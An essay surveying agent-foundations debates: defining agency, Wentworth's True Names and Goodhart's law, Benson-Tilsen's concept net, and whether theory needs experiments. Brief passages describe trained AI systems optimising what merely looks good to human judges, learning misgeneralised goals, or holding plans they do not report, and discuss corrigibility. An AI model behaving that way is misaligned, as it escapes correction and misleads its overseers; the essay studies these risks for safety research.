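These doubts are about whether a definition of agency would be useful. Someone could define agency correctly and still learn nothing practical from the definition about a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The author thought the research was least likely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the systems of 2017. That doubt is at least as reasonable now as it was then, because the most capable systems are still neural networks.

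### Two traps and a table

In 2021 Shimi proposed a mathematical definition of goal-directedness based only on behaviour. John Wentworth objected that it was ad hoc. Shimi came to agree, and wrote about two traps that people used to mathematics fall into.

One mistake is to formalise too soon. A researcher who is tired of vague arguments writes down a definition, feels relieved to be doing mathematics again, and starts proving theorems about it without checking that it fits the concept. Shimi admitted that he had even written an essay arguing that he didn't need to consider how people would use the definition.

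The other trap is to judge the definition by a mathematician's standards, such as sophistication, elegance and generality. In Shimi's experience, this work mostly needs basic mathematical objects such as graphs and probabilities. He would choose a clumsy definition that keeps a crucial detail over an elegant one that loses it. He added that people trained in philosophy or the social sciences may need the opposite advice, to try more mathematical models.

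Wentworth explained what is wrong with an ad hoc definition by comparing intuitive arguments to equations. Suppose our intuitions about a concept tell us that it satisfies

x² + y² + z² = 1,

which describes a sphere, but we also believe that the concept is a circle. We can get a circle by adding the equation z = 4x − y, which cuts the sphere with a plane. But z = 0 or z = 2x would also have given a circle. Whatever we prove about our circle may be perfectly valid, and we have no reason to expect it to hold for the circle we had in mind.

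When a reader asked why only one definition should fit, Wentworth answered that more than one could. If our intuitions fit many circles, he said, the definition should cover all of them, and if the concept has blurred edges, probabilities can represent the blur. He also distinguished being ad hoc from lacking rigour. He thought infinitesimals were at first a less ad hoc basis for calculus than ε and δ because they matched people's intuitions better, even though nobody had yet made them rigorous.

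Only one formula met Shannon's three requirements, but researchers rarely know enough requirements at the start to narrow the choice to one. Wentworth advises looking at what people want the concept for, and working from at least three uses that differ as much as possible. He compares this to finding a point on a map by taking bearings from several places. For agency, the uses might be predicting a chess program's next move, finding out what goal a language model learned in training, and explaining how a bacterium finds food. A definition made only for the chess program could take the list of possible actions from the rules of chess. A bacterium has no such list, so a researcher who considered both would notice that the definition has to say where the list comes from.

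Another researcher told Shimi not to expect a formal definition of agency, any more than one of "table" or "democracy". On this view, agency is a loose cluster of traits, and researchers should study the ones that matter for their purpose. To make AI safer, they could ask which habits of thought dangerous systems would share, such as making long-term plans. They could then pick out the habits that add a lot to the danger and little to the system's abilities, and look for training methods that prevent them. Shimi agreed that a definition should serve a purpose, but he still expected to find a core concept that people could adapt to each use, as Halpern does with causation.

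Researchers who want guarantees about every agent of some kind have to prove them, and they can't do that with a loose cluster of traits. The comparison with tables is therefore fair only for everyday purposes. Carpenters manage without a definition of a table, and nobody needs to prove that something is impossible for every table.

### True Names

Wentworth gave his main reason for wanting an exact definition in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). His argument starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a stand-in for what people want stops being a good one when they optimise for it. In a well-known story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded it for total weight instead, it made heavy lumps of steel.

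Wentworth expects something similar if developers train a powerful AI system on people's judgements of what is good. Where the judges are wrong, training will favour what looks good to them. Even if they are always right, the system may learn a goal that matches their judgements only in situations like those in training, just as evolution selected people for having children but people now use condoms. With either problem, the results would look fine at first but move further from what is good as the system got better at pursuing its goal.

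A True Name, in Wentworth's sense, is a definition that doesn't fail in this way. His example is a secure electronic device that might leak information by radio. If its designers only make sure that the radio signal is uncorrelated with the signals inside the device, an adversary may still extract information with more complicated statistics. But if the mutual information between them is zero, no analysis of the radio signal will reveal anything about the signals inside.

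That guarantee holds only for the variables in the calculation, so an exact concept can withstand a very clever adversary and still fail because someone applied it to the wrong variables. Suppose the device holds two secret random bits, A and B, and broadcasts 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The broadcast has zero mutual information with A and zero with B, but one bit with the pair, so a spy who learns A some other way can work out B. The designers may also have forgotten to include the power cable, which could leak information too.

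Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Competition and reputation led manufacturers to make decent nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines each letter of a message with a fresh random letter, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people have got markets and ciphers wrong many times, often with disastrous results, because it is hard to see which parts of a working method are essential. He fears that with powerful AI nobody would notice the mistake until it was too late.

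He proposes recognising a True Name by showing, through proof and experiment, that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. He illustrates the search with force, imagining that it is 1665 and all we have is the feeling of pushing and pulling. We notice that heavier things take more of a push, and that a harder push makes a thing speed up faster, so force probably has something to do with mass and acceleration. People already had a good concept of mass, but we would have to define acceleration before going further.

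We could measure force by how far it stretches a spring. We can trust this measure because it agrees with the law that force equals mass times acceleration. A pull that accelerates a one-kilogram cart at 2 metres per second squared accelerates a two-kilogram cart at 1, and the same relation holds for stones, boats and everything else we try. Wentworth says that measures of mathematical concepts, such as information, are usually justified by proofs instead of experiments.

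He thinks anyone who tries to define human values will be led to agency in the same way. To express mathematically that Alice wants an apple, we might give her a utility function whose inputs are variables in her model of the world. We then need to know what such a model is and what makes one of its variables stand for an actual apple. One reader thought this pedantic. A program could represent the apple as an object with a single property, its owner, and give Alice more utility when the owner is "Alice". That is enough for a puzzle about two people who want the same apple, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants a robot to fetch an apple rather than just edit the record of who owns it.

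The most serious objection in the discussion is that a definition can be exact and still capture the wrong thing. MIRI's research on "tiling agents" precisely described agents that build successors and can prove things about them. But perhaps nobody needs such proofs. An exact theory may also be too far removed from a question to answer it in practice. Physicists know the laws that govern how a protein folds, yet biologists needed the neural network AlphaFold to predict proteins' shapes. Some concepts, such as "crab" or "ghost", may also have no True Name.

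A defender replied that concepts usually look messy before someone finds the theory behind them. Isaac Newton's early notes on optics are largely a list of facts, and only hindsight shows which ones mattered. The defender also expected the successful definition to be of something near the original concept. For example, it may be hopeless to define "crab", but it might be possible to define how crab-like animals use abstractions to achieve their goals. A messy start therefore doesn't rule out success, but this is no particular reason to expect success with agency. Wentworth's test could expose the flaws in a definition like that of tiling agents, but only if people have first agreed on which other properties they expect agents to have.

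### Revising many concepts at once

In *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that the concepts people need for safe AI depend on one another so much that nobody can repair them one at a time. By contrast, people needed only two other concepts to define force.

His example is *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that accepts correction. One plausible suggestion is that a corrigible system believes it has flaws, and that its ways of finding and correcting flaws may be flawed too. But this relies on "flaw", "believes" and "correct", none of which has a definition that works here. Most people give up at about the point where they find that defining "flaw" requires knowing what the system is trying to do, and that "trying" is no clearer.

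Benson-Tilsen proposes working on all the concepts together, and lists about a hundred, from "agency" and "goal" to "boundary" and "time". For each one, researchers would collect examples, intuitions, existing formal versions, statements that use the concept, and contradictions in how people use it. None of the results would be final, but someone working on corrigibility would find the concepts of "flaw" and "trying" clear enough to use.

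He also shows how a partial definition can replace the idea that made a concept attractive. Suppose someone hopes to make AI safe by making it honest, because they think an honest mind speaks from the same viewpoint from which it plans, and so can't have plans it doesn't report. They train a second program to report what the AI knows. This program can learn to report where the cheese is in a maze, because its trainers can check the answer. But a program that reports a few checkable facts doesn't speak from the viewpoint from which the AI plans, and its designers may never notice that they have changed the goal.

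Dropping a troublesome concept may not help either. People who try to avoid talking about what an AI system wants still have to explain what determines the effects of its planning, and they tend to reinvent "wanting" in a worse form.

Benson-Tilsen calls his method the obvious thing to try, but doesn't claim that it would work. With a hundred provisional concepts, researchers might never know whether any one of them is right. Shannon did the reverse and made a lot of progress by leaving the meaning of messages out of his theory. It is less clear that a theory of agents can leave out wanting.

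### Could agency be understood without experiments?

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says he spends his working day reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. People often ask him what experiments he plans, but he can hardly think how one would help. The agents he worries about don't exist yet and would be dangerous to build, and he doesn't think current AI models show what he wants to understand. He believes that we already know enough facts about agents, just as a set of axioms already settles whether a conjecture is true, but that we still lack understanding.

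He says chemists couldn't have worked like this, because everyday experience fits many different theories of matter. But he thinks computation was different, because a computation is the same whether people or transistors carry it out. Archimedes knew people who could calculate, but he probably couldn't have discovered the theory of computability, because nothing in his experience would have suggested a general computing machine. Charles Babbage's contemporaries in the nineteenth century could have discovered it, before electronics existed.

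Altair also wrote that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two readers corrected him, pointing out that Turing wanted to solve Hilbert's problem and worked on actual machines later. The correction matters for the analogy because Turing knew from Hilbert's problem what his definition had to do, while researchers on agency have no goal as definite.

An anonymous critic replied to the essay, arguing that we find out through experiments whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real. People and current AI models both act like agents in some ways and not in others, and the critic argued that a theory of agency should identify which ways. If it explains nothing about either people or current models, the critic wrote, we have little reason to trust it about future machines.

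The critic also objected to using computation as the example. Computation may have been unusually easy to formalise, and people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. If people had tried to formalise a hundred intuitive concepts and succeeded with five, someone who read only about the famous cases would see five successes out of five. Anyone who expects the same success with agency is assuming that it is one of those five.

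A commenter called aysja replied with a list of ideas that came mainly from thinking, including Einstein's on simultaneity, Galileo's on motion, Shannon's theory of information and Turing's machines. The commenter also pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate doesn't measure how valuable the successes are. If one theory in a hundred works, developing all hundred may still be worth the effort. The critic answered that the successful theories survived because scientists checked theories against observations and threw out the ones that failed.

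That is true of Einstein's and Galileo's ideas, but it fits Turing's poorly. Logicians accepted his definition without anyone testing it in a laboratory. He did rely on facts about people, such as how many symbols they can take in at a glance, but these were so familiar that he needed no experiment to establish them. Altair's position depends on whether the important facts about agents are equally familiar, and the disagreements over thermostats and companies suggest that some of them aren't.

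Altair then softened his position, saying that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic and hoped for a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems. After more than three years he had no theory ready to test, and he said he wouldn't be surprised to need several more years.

Mateusz Bagiński accepted that agency might be like computation but thought it might equally be like the subjects complexity researchers study, where they can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. His example was Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of its mass, so that an animal 16 times as heavy uses about 8 times as much energy. Biologists first found the pattern in data. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived it from the way bodies distribute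 resources, which they would hardly have known to do without the data.

Cole Wyeth predicted that language models would be fairly good at imitating Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction without special training, and a test seemed to support this. He mentioned the result as a small success for theory, though he called the connection very loose. The example still shows that ideas from this field can lead to experiments on existing models.

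The critic had quoted Richard Ngo's earlier argument that simple mathematical theories suit astronomy because the motion of planets is easy to formalise, while people who study happiness or start-up companies do better by trying things out. Ngo replied in the thread that he now holds nearly the opposite view and would treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

In another discussion, *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a commenter defended theory by arguing that nobody can experiment on superintelligent machines before they exist. This is a good reason to want theory, but the theory should still be tested on things we can examine. A definition of agency also applies to bacteria, chess programs and people, and if it gets those wrong, we should trust it less about superintelligent machines.

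*Bunk in AF* (June 2026), the second of two short essays by the same author, rejects the popular compromise that agent foundations "needs more empirical grounding". The author thinks there are only two sensible views. The first is that agency has a self-contained theory, like computability, to which experiments can add nothing. The second is that it has no such theory, and researchers should test something else instead of trying to save the field. The essay imagines Alice, who holds the first view, and Bob, who holds the second. They agree that much of the existing work is worthless and that some of it would benefit from experiments. Alice sees the failures as normal in a young field and would hand the testable parts over to other fields, while Bob sees the failures as evidence that there is no field.

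Building a computer proves nothing new in the theory of computability, but that argument overlooks the step from the intuitive concept to the theory. Whether a theorem follows from a definition of agency is a mathematical question, while whether the systems we call agents meet the definition is partly an empirical one. Researchers can work on both. For example, Kenton and colleagues' definition comes with a proof and also specifies what to change in a real system to see how it responds. So the compromise has a clear meaning, though anyone who recommends it should say which claim they want to test.

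### One theory or many mechanisms

All of this assumes that agency is one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think there are different kinds of agency. Within agent foundations, the main statement of a similar view is the 2026 essay *We are confused about agency*, whose title is a phrase that people in the field often repeat.

The essay's author, who works in the field, dislikes the phrase because "confused" suggests that nobody has the right concepts even to begin. The author is about 65% confident that this is wrong. Economists, statisticians, game theorists and computer scientists have all studied agents, and they share powerful tools such as probability theory. The author compares agency to life. All living things evolve, nearly all carry their genes in DNA, and thermodynamics limits what any of them can do, but they otherwise work by many different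 mechanisms that no single theory covers. Agency may likewise have some general principles and limits and many different mechanisms.

On this view, researchers should work on narrower questions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. The author thinks people are confused about how to make AI safe, but this is a smaller claim than saying they are confused about agency.

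One critic replied that the phrase means something else. The field's theory that agents maximise expected utility has anomalies. Physicists before Einstein also had equations that used space and time successfully, but telling them to stick to practical problems would have been a mistake, because they needed to follow the anomalies to a new theory that changed the basic concepts.

The essay's author answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that its failures involve bounded agents, which have limited time and computing power and for which there may be no elegant theory. The author also said that making AI safe is an engineering problem, more like landing on the Moon than discovering relativity. Another commenter objected that engineers planning a Moon landing already know the relevant physics, while AI safety researchers are perhaps at the stage of the first rocket equation.

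The same commenter suggested that any theory of bounded agents should turn into a theory of ideal agents as the limits on time and computing power disappear, much as Einstein's mechanics gives Newton's results at low speeds. This requirement would help to rule out bad theories. But, as the author replied, it only describes what a good theory would be like and doesn't show that one exists.

The comparison with life can also support the other side. Before Darwin, biologists had an extensive literature and a good classification system, but they did not know how much they were missing. One commenter argued that knowing a lot about agents is therefore weak evidence that we have the right concepts. Variety does not rule out understanding either. A laptop's operating system has to handle a keyboard, a screen and many other devices, so no short description could cover all of it, yet engineers build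 it on a few clear principles.

Someone else in these discussions compared "agent" to "organic" as chemists used the word in the early nineteenth century. They could sort most substances into organic and inorganic without knowing what the difference was. They couldn't define the word by choosing between known meanings, because they first had to discover atoms and molecules and learn that the difference had to do with carbon. The boundary of agency could likewise depend on something nobody has thought of yet. Even after discovering it, researchers would have to settle some cases by convention, as chemists do when they class carbon dioxide as inorganic although it contains carbon.
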